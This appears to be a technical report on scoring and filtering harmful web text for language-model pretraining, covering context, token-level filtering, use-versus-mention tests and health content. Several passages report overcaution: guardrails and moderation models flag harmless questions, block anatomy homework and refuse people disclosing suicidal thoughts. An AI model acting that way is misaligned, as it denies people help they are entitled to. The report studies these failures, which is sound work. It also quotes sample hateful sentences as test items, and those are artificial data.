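Truncating a long document, so that only the beginning is scored, takes less compute than any other way of handling it. Common limits are 512 tokens (about 400 English words) and 1,024 tokens (about 800 words). A harmful passage at a random place in a 4,096-token page has a one in four chance of falling within the first 1,024 tokens. Readers' comments usually come at the end of a page, so a truncating scorer may score a harmless article and miss abuse in the comments.

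In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, the Microsoft team tested the same type of model with limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens. The longer limit raised recall from 0.79 to 0.81 and F1 from 0.83 to 0.85. The gain may be small because most harmful pages are recognizable from their opening, as a hate group's home page would be, or because many test pages were short. These scores cover all pages together, so they don't show how much truncation matters for long documents with one harmful passage. A developer could test this by moving a known harmful passage from the start of a document to the middle and then the end.

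Newer language models can read an entire page at once but may still overlook part of it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Given single comments from a toxicity dataset, Llama 3 found 98% of the toxic ones, but it flagged 37% of all comments when only 11% were toxic, giving it a precision of 28%. Qwen 2.5 did better, finding 94% of the toxic comments with a precision of 47%.

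The researchers then mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked the models for the numbers of the harmful ones. Llama 3 now flagged a more realistic share of sentences. But recall fell as the lists grew, and the models generally found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning. The sentences in a list were unrelated and could not clarify each other's meaning, so the experiment measures the drawbacks of length without the benefits of context. Today's larger models probably miss less, but a developer should check this before using one to score whole documents in a single pass.

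### How much the surrounding text changes a label

Developers could score each sentence on its own if context rarely changed the label. Most research on how often context changes a label uses online comments, where the context is the comment being answered.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

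Five percent is a large share when so few of the comments were toxic. The group without context called 11 toxic, and the group with context called 16. These figures imply that the groups agreed on only 7 of the 20 comments that either called toxic. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary variation, because the groups were made up of different people and only three from each judged a given comment. Still, labels can be quite unstable for the comments a filter would act on, even if few labels change overall.

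A larger experiment found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) had five people rate each of 10,000 news comments with the previous comment visible, then compared these ratings with existing ones made without it. With the previous comment visible, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. The yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3%. The earlier ratings came from different people, about ten per comment, so small changes in the share may reflect the difference in panel size. One of the paper's examples is "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until the reader learns that it answers a question about a film title.

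Context seems to matter more for stance than for toxicity. When the annotators for *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* had to choose between hate, counter-speech and neutral, most labels changed depending on whether they saw the previous comment. The comparison is rough because the Reddit comments in that project differ from the comments in the other two. But the difference makes sense, because people can recognize a rude reply on its own but need to know what it is replying to before they can tell whether it opposes hatred. The 5% figures are therefore little reassurance to a developer who wants to separate endorsement from discussion.

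Automatic scorers do not always benefit from context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no improvement when they gave a range of classifiers the previous comment. Xenos and colleagues suggest that this is because comments that need context are so rare that an improvement on them disappears in the average. When they tested Perspective only on comments whose ratings had changed noticeably with context, adding the previous comment reduced its error.

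Results with language models are mixed too. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) found that adding a short description of the video or post under discussion raised recall by an average of 12 percentage points across four models. All four missed "Why did they elect a sick person?" until they were given the context that the comment was about a politician struggling in an interview. A model can also raise recall by flagging more comments, so precision needs checking as well.

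In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier received background information that a language model had written for each post. With this background, it missed 158 hateful posts (3.6% of the test set) that it had caught without it, and wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts that it had previously passed. Many of the misses were short, openly hateful posts with a long explanation attached, which may have made the whole input look descriptive. Real surrounding text could have the same effect if it is much longer than the passage being scored.

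A model's existing bias may also distort how it uses context. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 is biased against the word "you", which makes it score later replies in a thread as more toxic than they are. Yue and Vance found that this false increase was 1.29 percentage points per level of reply when the model scored each reply alone, and 1.59 when the previous comment was included.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that toxicity arises when an audience interprets an act of communication within a social setting, and isn't contained in the words themselves. A developer can't reconstruct the audience of every web page, but the crawl usually includes the page's title, address and neighbouring paragraphs, which are easy to add to the scorer's input.

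### Filtering tokens to remove medicine and keep biology

The evidence so far favours larger units, or at least more context. The best argument for very small units comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford tried to keep a language model from learning medicine while it still learned biology, a closely related subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

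#### Labelling the tokens

Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder to find examples of medical tokens. This tool breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and stood next to a medical token. The second rule let the labels cover phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

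They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. Its F1 on held-out web pages was 0.89. When the researchers labelled only whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of the sentence or document containing it, the resulting filter was only slightly less effective. Random errors mattered more, and even a small increase in the error rate weakened the filter considerably.

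#### Masking and removal

During training, a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and its loss measures how poor the predictions are. The training process adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering tokens:

- **Loss masking** leaves the medical tokens in the text, so the model can read them as context, but doesn't adjust the weights for its predictions of them.
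- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it either.

For comparison, they trained some models on unfiltered data and others on a corpus with whole medical documents removed. They trained the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

One experiment, using models with 521 million parameters, varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same damage to medical predictions, token filtering damaged biology predictions less than document filtering did. One reason is that the document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Medical tokens also appeared in many documents on other subjects, and only about 23% of all documents had none.

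#### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. For their largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. For both methods, the slowdown grew with model size.

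The models' answers also showed the loss of knowledge. The filtered models scored at about chance level on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered that "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute". Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

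The model with token removal learned to recognise and refuse medical questions despite lacking medical knowledge. After training to refuse such questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused ordinary requests no more than before. The model with document filtering did poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Someone with access to the weights can still teach a filtered model medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much as undoing RMU, so token removal took almost nine times as much text to undo as document filtering.

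Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated this comparison with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and found a much smaller advantage for token removal. Undoing it took 1.3 times as much text as undoing document filtering at the smallest model size and 2.2 times as much at the largest. At the largest size, token removal also increased the loss on biology questions more than twice as much as document filtering did. Both methods removed 20% of tokens at that size, but token removal takes only tokens that look medical, so it removes more of the subject and its related vocabulary. A fairer test would compare the methods when they do equal damage to biology performance. Still, the nine-fold advantage may depend on model size and training method, and a developer shouldn't count on it.

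#### Why the result does not extend to stance

Rathi and Radford filtered by topic. A token classifier can do this well without knowing what the author thinks, because "catheter" is a medical word whether the author recommends catheters or warns against them. Stance is harder to judge from single tokens. The hateful web page and the court record both contain "Drive", "out" and "every family", none of which is hateful in itself, and the two texts differ in who is speaking. In the polite essay, it's unclear which tokens a filter should remove, because the endorsement depends on how the sentences fit together.

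The researchers draw a similar distinction to explain the refusal results. A model without medical knowledge can recognise a medical question because the question contains tokens the model has hardly seen. They argue that a model can't recognise toxic text this way, because it will have seen the same tokens in harmless settings. They suggest that their results probably extend to filtering for character traits and misalignment, but they did not test this.

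A token classifier that reads in both directions could in principle learn to recognise quotation. To test this, a developer would need pairs of texts in which the same words appear once as the author's own and once as a quotation that the author rejects. If the classifier gave the shared words the same scores in both, it would have learned topic or vocabulary instead of stance. Token filtering is a promising way to remove a subject or a kind of technical detail, but its ability to remove endorsement remains unproven until someone runs such a test.

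### Finding passages and judging them in context

A developer can use a small unit to find possible harm and a larger one to judge it. Xenos and colleagues built something close to the first step. They trained a model to predict which comments people would rate differently with context, then used it to pick 250 from a collection of two million. The selection contained clearly more context-dependent comments than a random one. The model read only the comment itself, so a first pass that takes little compute can identify which texts deserve a closer look.

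For training documents, the first stage scores every passage with a small classifier. The passages should overlap and cover the whole document, so that no harmful text is missed because it was truncated or split between passages. The developer sets a low threshold to favour recall and records the position of each flagged passage, but doesn't remove anything yet.

In the second stage, a larger language model reads each flagged passage along with the page's title and address and a few hundred words on either side. The prompt marks the passage as the one to judge, so a short call for violence should be harder to miss in a long, otherwise harmless page. The model fills in the fields for stance, attribution and usable detail. If it answers "unclear", it can read more, since a villain's speech in a novel may take a chapter to interpret. A fixed rule then flags the document if any passage endorses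 harm. This rule still takes a maximum, but over far fewer passages, each judged in context.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents contain endorsement. The first stage flags 90 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the harmless documents. Removing every flagged document at this point would give a precision of about 15%. If the second stage confirms 90% of the flagged harmful documents and 10% of the flagged harmless ones, 81 harmful and about 50 harmless documents remain. Precision rises to 62%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones on whole documents that people have labelled.

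Only 585 of the 10,000 documents go to the larger model. At the rate given earlier for commenting on pages with a mid-sized model, sending 6% of Reflection AI's 97 billion pages to the second stage would take about 1.5 million GPU hours, compared with 25 million for all of them. That is still a lot of compute, so a developer might train a medium-sized classifier on a sample of the larger model's judgements.

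The second stage can't recover anything the first one misses. The essay on the Orlans' departure contains no slur or threat, so a small classifier may not pass it on. The developer can estimate how often this happens by also sending a random sample of unflagged documents to the second stage.

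## Testing on counter-speech and quotation

A scorer that reads a passage in context can still mistake a quoted slogan for the author's own words. Developers can measure how often this happens with paired tests, in which one text uses a harmful phrase and the other only mentions it. The scorer should flag only the text that uses the phrase.

### Building the pairs

To build a pair, a developer writes a harmful sentence and then a second text that quotes and rejects it, changing as little else as possible. The texts should be similar in length and subject so that a scorer can't use those differences to tell them apart. Adding a version that quotes the sentence with approval helps, because otherwise a scorer could pass the test by treating everything inside quotation marks as harmless.

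| Version | Text | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "The mudfeet are thieves, and everyone in the valley knows it." | Flag |
| Mention that rejects | "Whoever wrote 'the mudfeet are thieves' has never met an Orlan farmer." | Pass |
| Mention that approves | "My grandfather said 'the mudfeet are thieves', and he was right." | Flag |

The scorer should get credit only for sets in which all three results are correct. A scorer that flags everything labels two-thirds of the texts correctly but gets no sets right. Random guessing gets one set in eight right.

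Developers can produce many sets from one template by changing the group and the accusation. Each template still tests only one sentence pattern, so 50 templates with two groups each are more informative than two templates with 50 groups each.

### HateCheck

In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built a test of this kind for hate-speech classifiers. They first interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee said that people quote someone to call them out, "but that will get picked up by the system". The finished test has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each testing one ability. The researchers wrote every harmless text as a contrast to a hateful one. Five annotators checked each text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them agreed with its intended label.

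They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they had trained further on labelled tweets. The table gives the share of texts that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Type of text | Example | Correct label | BERT, two versions | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statement | "[Group] are scum." | Hateful | 91.4%, 80.7% | 98.6% | 10.0% |
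| Rebuttal that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful | 26.6%, 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Rebuttal that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | Not hateful | 29.1%, 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8%, 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective caught nearly all the dehumanising statements but wrongly flagged more than four in five of the rebuttals. It did even worse on negated hate, which contains no quotation. It therefore often failed to account for words that reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase, whether or not the phrase was quoted.

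SiftNinja flags much less counter-speech, but it also caught only 9% of all the hateful texts in HateCheck, and a classifier that flags almost nothing will pass most rebuttals. If the first two rows of the table were exact pairs, SiftNinja could classify both texts correctly in at most 10% of pairs, and Perspective in at most 15.6%.

If a developer trains a failing scorer on the test itself, a high score afterwards may mean only that the scorer has learned the test's sentence patterns. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, trained BERT on HateCheck, leaving out some parts each time. Training improved results on a missing group of texts if related groups remained. For instance, results on negated hate improved when the training data still included hate phrased as a negated compliment. Training did not help when they left out a whole class of related groups, and results on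 ordinary tweets got worse.

### Mistaking mention for use

HateCheck's rebuttals are short sentences that researchers wrote for the test. Gligorić and colleagues used replies that people had written to specific hateful or false statements. The replies to hate came from two collections of counter-speech by human experts. The replies to misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, were social media posts and responses by recruited participants.

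The researchers gave language models two tasks. One was to say whether a text used or mentioned harmful language. The other was to say whether the text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It mistook use for mention in only 4.4% of the original hateful statements and 3.9% of the original misinformation.

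On the second task, both kinds of error varied widely between scorers:

| Task and scorer | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate: ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Hate: Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Hate: Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| Hate: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Hate: GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation: RoBERTa fake news | 97.9% | 5.1% |
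| Misinformation: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Misinformation: GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

Perspective's insult score has the lowest false positive rate for detecting hate, but it misses three in five hateful statements. GPT-4 has the lowest average of false positive and false negative rates on both tasks. However, the percentages imply that the main test had only 90 replies to hate, so GPT-4's 8.9% is eight replies.

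Gligorić and colleagues argue that errors on the first task lead to errors on the second. When GPT-4 mistook a reply's mention for use, it also labelled the reply harmful 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it recognised the mention. Most of this evidence comes from replies to misinformation. For replies to hate alone, the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some replies may also be harder to understand, which would cause errors on both tasks without one causing the other.

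GPT-4 did better on misinformation when a reply contained blunt words such as "fake" or "lying", and worse when the reply contained "vaccine" or "gene therapy". For hate, its false positive rate was 12.2% on replies defending Jewish people and 1.2% on replies defending women. A test set should therefore include mild rebuttals as well as angry ones, and the developer should report results for each target group.

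### Explaining quotation in the prompt

If a model makes these errors because it overlooks quotation, explaining the distinction should help. Gligorić and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt:

- **Examples** of hateful statements and of replies that mention them, with the correct labels.
- **An instruction** that quoting, referring to or paraphrasing hate in order to rebut it is not hateful.
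- **A combined prompt** with definitions of use and mention, the instruction, and examples that first work out whether the language is used or mentioned and then give the label.

They wrote similar prompts for misinformation. With GPT-4, the share of harmless replies flagged fell in every case:

| Prompt | Replies to hate flagged | Replies to misinformation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 10.2% |
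| With examples | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| With the instruction | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Combined | 1.6% | 4.2% |

The combined prompt lowered recall only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation. False positives fell when the researchers changed the prompt, which is better evidence that confusion about quotation causes them than the correlation between the two tasks is. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, the loss of recall was larger: the combined prompt cut false positives on misinformation by 73% but also cut recall by 27%.

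Every mention in the prompt's examples and in the test is a rebuttal, so the experiment can't show whether the prompt makes GPT-4 too lenient towards people who quote hatred with approval. The third version in the sets about the Orlans would test this.

Later studies suggest caution about both examples and definitions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared ways of choosing the examples in a moderation prompt. When the researchers switched from prototypical examples to what they call contextual ones, the share of random posts that Gemma 3 flagged rose from 28.1% to 55.1%. Human annotators flagged 2.4%, and Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% throughout.

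*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tests different definitions of hate speech on HateCheck. Telling Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, that attacks on someone's ideas or personality are not hate speech lowered its error rate on misleading harmless texts from 34.8% to 23.3%, but the same change raised its error rate on hate with altered spellings from 20.8% to 29.2%. A developer should rerun the whole test after any change to the prompt, including the parts that contain openly hateful text.

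### Results on newer models

Small language models can still be as bad at recognising counter-speech as the classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested. Melis and colleagues found that the best of the three models they tested, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, wrongly labelled as hateful 93.75% of rebuttals such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

Larger models have not solved the problem in other languages either. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck to languages of Southeast Asia and tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o3. Although o3 had an F1 above 80 in all eight languages, the models generally did worst on texts that quote or refer to hatred in order to condemn it. Training the open models on labelled social media posts reduced several of their weaknesses but did not remove them.

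In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now superseded, and two open models. They asked each model to apply one criterion at a time. For one criterion, which concerned only harmful wording, they told the models to ignore quoted or joking terms unless these were severe, repeated or dominant. The models often flagged such terms anyway.

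Another criterion covered the author's harmful intent and excluded quotation, criticism and reporting. On a sample of online comments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were both over 90% accurate on this criterion because few comments had such intent. GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the comments that did, and Gemini found 25%. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, they found 90% and 80% respectively. The reference labels came from a fixed rule applied to scores from GPT-4.1, so some of the misses may be labelling errors. Even so, a developer who tells a scorer to excuse quotation needs to check that it still detects harmful intent in the author's own statements.

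Guardrail models have become better at not flagging harmless requests that contain alarming words. XSTest is a set of such requests, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. Arbiter, the guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flags 4.8% of them. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flags 4.0%. Working out what a writer thinks of a sentence they have quoted is a related problem, but it is harder than recognising that "bomb" can mean "fail".

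Other guardrails avoid false positives partly by missing harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four of them, and all four wrongly flagged fewer harmless texts than the average general-purpose language model. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Results for guardrails may also not apply to the filters that developers run on training data. Stranisci and colleagues ran guardrails and filters on the same sentences and found that three of the four filters, including Dolma's classifier, agreed only weakly with the guardrails. The fourth, the Shutterstock word list, agreed moderately at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 to 0.50.

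The problem has probably shrunk most for large models reading short English replies. GPT-4 with the combined prompt wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the replies to hate. There is much less evidence of progress for small models, which are the ones developers can afford to run on a whole corpus.

### Harder cases

#### Quotation marks

Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those without them, even though one might expect the marks to help a scorer recognise a mention. The likely reason is that people who quote word for word repeat harsher language. The percentages imply that only 20 of these replies had quotation marks, and the researchers compared different replies instead of the same reply with and without them. A developer can isolate the effect by removing the quotation marks from each test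 text and scoring it again.

#### Sarcasm

Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because the people they interviewed disagreed about which jokes are hateful. A sarcastic rebuttal can look like endorsement: "Yes, drive out the mudfeet. Who needs bread?" A reader who knows that the Orlans grow the valley's wheat will recognise the sarcasm, but a scorer may not. Sarcastic texts belong in the test as a separate group. For each text, the developer can record how many annotators read it as sincere and check whether the scorer's confidence is lower when annotators disagree.

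#### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves, with pride or affection. This is use rather than mention, so a rule about quotation doesn't cover it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community labelled each post, and a majority judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of posts. The systems agreed poorly with the majority label, with a Cohen's kappa between -0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a guardrail model, flagged every reclaimed use, but it is designed to judge requests to chatbots, so this was a somewhat unfair test.

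Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some models and made others worse. A statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy raised ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. But the gain came from lower harm scores for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, which also makes real abuse easier to miss.

The correct label also depends on who is speaking. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but a web page often gives no way to check that. When the page gives no clue, the stance label should again be "unclear".

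#### Abusive rebuttals

Collections of counter-speech contain few abusive replies, partly because of how researchers define the term. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, describes counter-speech as "non-aggressive". A scorer trained on such collections may rate any text that argues against hatred as harmless. One reply to the leaflet about the Orlans reads, "They call us mudfeet. Burn their houses down and see who is laughing." It opposes one group's hatred but calls for violence in return, so a developer who wants to remove endorsements of harm should flag it.

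*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) treats a reply's aggressiveness as a separate quality from its relevance, coherence and suitability. A test set can do the same by including two rebuttals of each statement, a calm one that the scorer should pass and a violent one that it should flag.

### From short replies to web pages

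Short tests are good at exposing weak scorers. If a scorer flags a sentence that calls a slur hurtful, there is little reason to trust it with a page of such sentences. Passing a short test is weaker evidence of a scorer's quality, and Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

HateCheck's texts average under nine words, so the rebuttal is always right next to the hateful phrase. A fact-check may print a leaflet in full and rebut it 600 words later, and an archive may introduce 20 speeches with one sentence of condemnation. But a web page often has a title, a publisher and several paragraphs that make its purpose obvious. Some scorers may therefore do better on pages than on short replies and others worse, even without the effect of splitting a page into small units.

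Paired tests also contain harmful and harmless texts in artificial proportions. Suppose a scorer catches 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 8.9% of rebuttals, as GPT-4 did with the original prompt. If the two kinds of text are equally common, its precision is 90%. With three rebuttals for every hateful text, precision falls to 75%, and with ten, to 47%. These figures leave out every other kind of harmless page. To predict precision, a developer has to estimate how common rebuttals are in the actual corpus.

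A page-level test can also use pairs. The developer inserts the same hateful passage into real opinion pages that endorse it and real fact-checks that reject it, then moves the rebuttal further from the passage in steps. People need to check each version, because moving the rebuttal can change how a page reads. If the scorer wrongly flags 5% of fact-checks when the rebuttal is in the next sentence and 30% when it is 1,000 words away, it probably needs more of the page in its input. If it flags 30% at every distance, more text is unlikely to help, and the developer should look at the scorer's prompt or training labels instead.

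## Testing on medical, sexual-health and recovery text

Health text contains alarming words as part of its ordinary vocabulary. A poisons handbook lists lethal doses, a sex-education page names genitals, and a person recovering from self-injury writes about cutting. These writers use the words as their own rather than quoting someone, as a fact-check does, so prompting a scorer to excuse quotation doesn't help. The scorer has to work out what the text encourages a reader to do.

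Single words can still mislead fairly recent systems. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation models on questions about pregnancy and the TikTok videos that answer them. OpenAI's model flagged "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. Such errors were rare. The model flagged 3.57% of the questions, equivalent to two out of 56, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma flagged none. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.2% of model-written answers, mostly as "specialized advice", a category that could cover almost any useful answer to a medical question. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that the controls blocked harmless questions about anatomy homework, largely because of keywords, but let through some medical advice that was unsuitable for children.

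### What C4's blocklist removed

The best-documented case is the C4 blocklist. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and kept ones about 430. This difference is expected when a single listed word removes a page, because longer pages are more likely to contain one.

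Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The researchers didn't count sexual-health pages separately, but the list includes the word "sex", so a page on safer sex would almost certainly have been removed.

Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. In a random sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of those were about same-sex marriage or dating. By its own standard, the list correctly removed most of the sampled pages, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

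Later audits of the same list found similar problems. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, the most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in that sample names a person, so some of the matches for "dick" probably refer to men named Dick. Stranisci and colleagues also found that the list over-flags mentions of transgender people. They asked their two annotators what harm would result from removing each sentence. The most common answer, given for 76 of the 500 sentences, was the loss of practical information, including health advice.

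*Towards Safer Pretraining* hints that C4's blocklist removes a larger share of sexual-health text than of sexual exploitation. The paper labels 0.5% of C4 and 1.4% of FineWeb as Topical sexual pages, such as clinical resources and advice on consent. It labels 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb as Toxic sexual pages. C4 has about a third of FineWeb's share of Topical pages but more than half its share of Toxic ones. The two corpora differ in other ways, so the blocklist may not be the only cause.

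### Twelve pages about self-harm

A scorer with a separate label for discussion should do better than a word list. *Towards Safer Pretraining* reports results for self-inflicted harm, a category that covers suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. Its test set has 38 Topical pages and 12 Toxic pages in this category. The prompt identified the Toxic pages with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.83.

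The prompt found 10 of the 12 Toxic pages about self-harm and wrongly flagged about seven others. Its precision was lower for self-harm than for the other four kinds of harm; for sexual content, it was 0.89. If all seven wrong flags were on Topical pages about self-harm, the prompt flagged 18% of the recovery programmes, clinical guidelines and similar pages that the Topical label was supposed to protect.

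Twelve pages are too few for precise estimates, however. The 95% confidence intervals are about 55% to 95% for recall and about 36% to 78% for precision. The prompt could be nearly as good on self-harm as on sexual content, or most of its flags could be wrong. A developer would need roughly 220 Toxic pages to estimate a recall of about 83% to within five percentage points.

HarmFormer's precision and recall for self-harm are both 0.88, but these scores again measure only its agreement with the prompt's labels, including the incorrect ones.

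The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much harmful text a corpus contains. The prompt labelled 1.6% of FineWeb pages Toxic for self-harm, the highest share of any harm in that corpus. Across the corpora, 91% of such cases concerned extreme dieting or "suicidal ideation". Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide, and people who describe such thoughts are not necessarily recommending it and may be asking for help.

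### Suicide: disclosure, prevention and encouragement

Researchers have distinguished kinds of writing about suicide for years. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, built classifiers to separate suicidal thoughts from news reports, memorials, campaigns and messages of support, because they wanted to find the most worrying posts. Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, focused instead on the effect on readers, because some coverage of suicide probably does harm and some may protect people.

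A developer who filters training data needs to ask whether a document encourages harm. A disclosure of suicidal thoughts may be the most urgent post for a crisis service and still contain nothing that encourages anyone else to attempt suicide.

Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, built a test around effects on readers. They collected 43,244 Korean posts, and medical experts labelled a selection of 452:

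- **Illegal:** encourages suicide or helps someone to carry it out.
- **Harmful:** clearly likely to cause suicide or self-harm, though legal.
- **Potentially harmful:** may trigger some readers but leave others unaffected or even help them.
- **Harmless:** helps prevent suicide or gives neutral information.
- **Unrelated** to suicide.

After the experts revised the guidelines, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, so trained people can apply these distinctions fairly consistently. The middle category is useful because a recovery account that describes an attempt in detail could belong there. Labeling it "safe" or "harmful" would hide disagreement about its effects.

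Detailed definitions greatly improved the models' results. Given only the category names, GPT-3.5 found 66% of the illegal and harmful posts. With descriptions of all five categories and their 25 subcategories, it found 87%. The reported scores imply that its precision rose from about 26% to 45%, so more than half of its flags were still wrong despite the high recall. GPT-4 did better, with an F1 of 77, and current models would probably score higher than both. Park and colleagues deliberately favoured recall because they expected a moderator to check every flag, but nobody checks each document that a filter removes from a training corpus.

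Translation also made the most dangerous posts harder to recognise. GPT-4 found 62% of the illegal posts in the original Korean but only 32% in its own English translation. Some slang and abbreviations lost their meaning, such as a Korean term for self-harm by bloodletting that became "blood donation". A developer with a multilingual corpus should therefore test each language on original text.

Language models can also fail by declining to answer. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examined eight models and found that their general mechanisms for refusing harmful requests also contributed to refusals when people disclosed suicidal thoughts and sought support. If a scoring program treats a refusal as a flag, it will remove such disclosures even though the model never scored them. It is safer to record refusals separately and send those texts to another model or a person.

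### Recovery from eating disorders

People in recovery from an eating disorder often describe the same behaviour that harmful pages promote. In *Tied In on TikTok*, Bickham, Chu and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini sort videos by whether they promoted eating disorders, promoted recovery, described personal experiences or offered social support. They tested it on two sets of 200 videos, one from earlier research and one labelled by two of the researchers.

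| Category | Precision, earlier set | Recall, earlier set | Precision, new set | Recall, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the disorder | 93% | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| Promotes recovery | 49% | 78% | 80% | 96% |
| Personal experience | 74% | 63% | 94% | 78% |
| Social support | 50% | 15% | 75% | 38% |

The results in the lower rows are less of a problem for a filter than they appear. If Gemini labels a personal experience as a recovery video, the developer still keeps it. Errors matter when they confuse the first category with any of the others.

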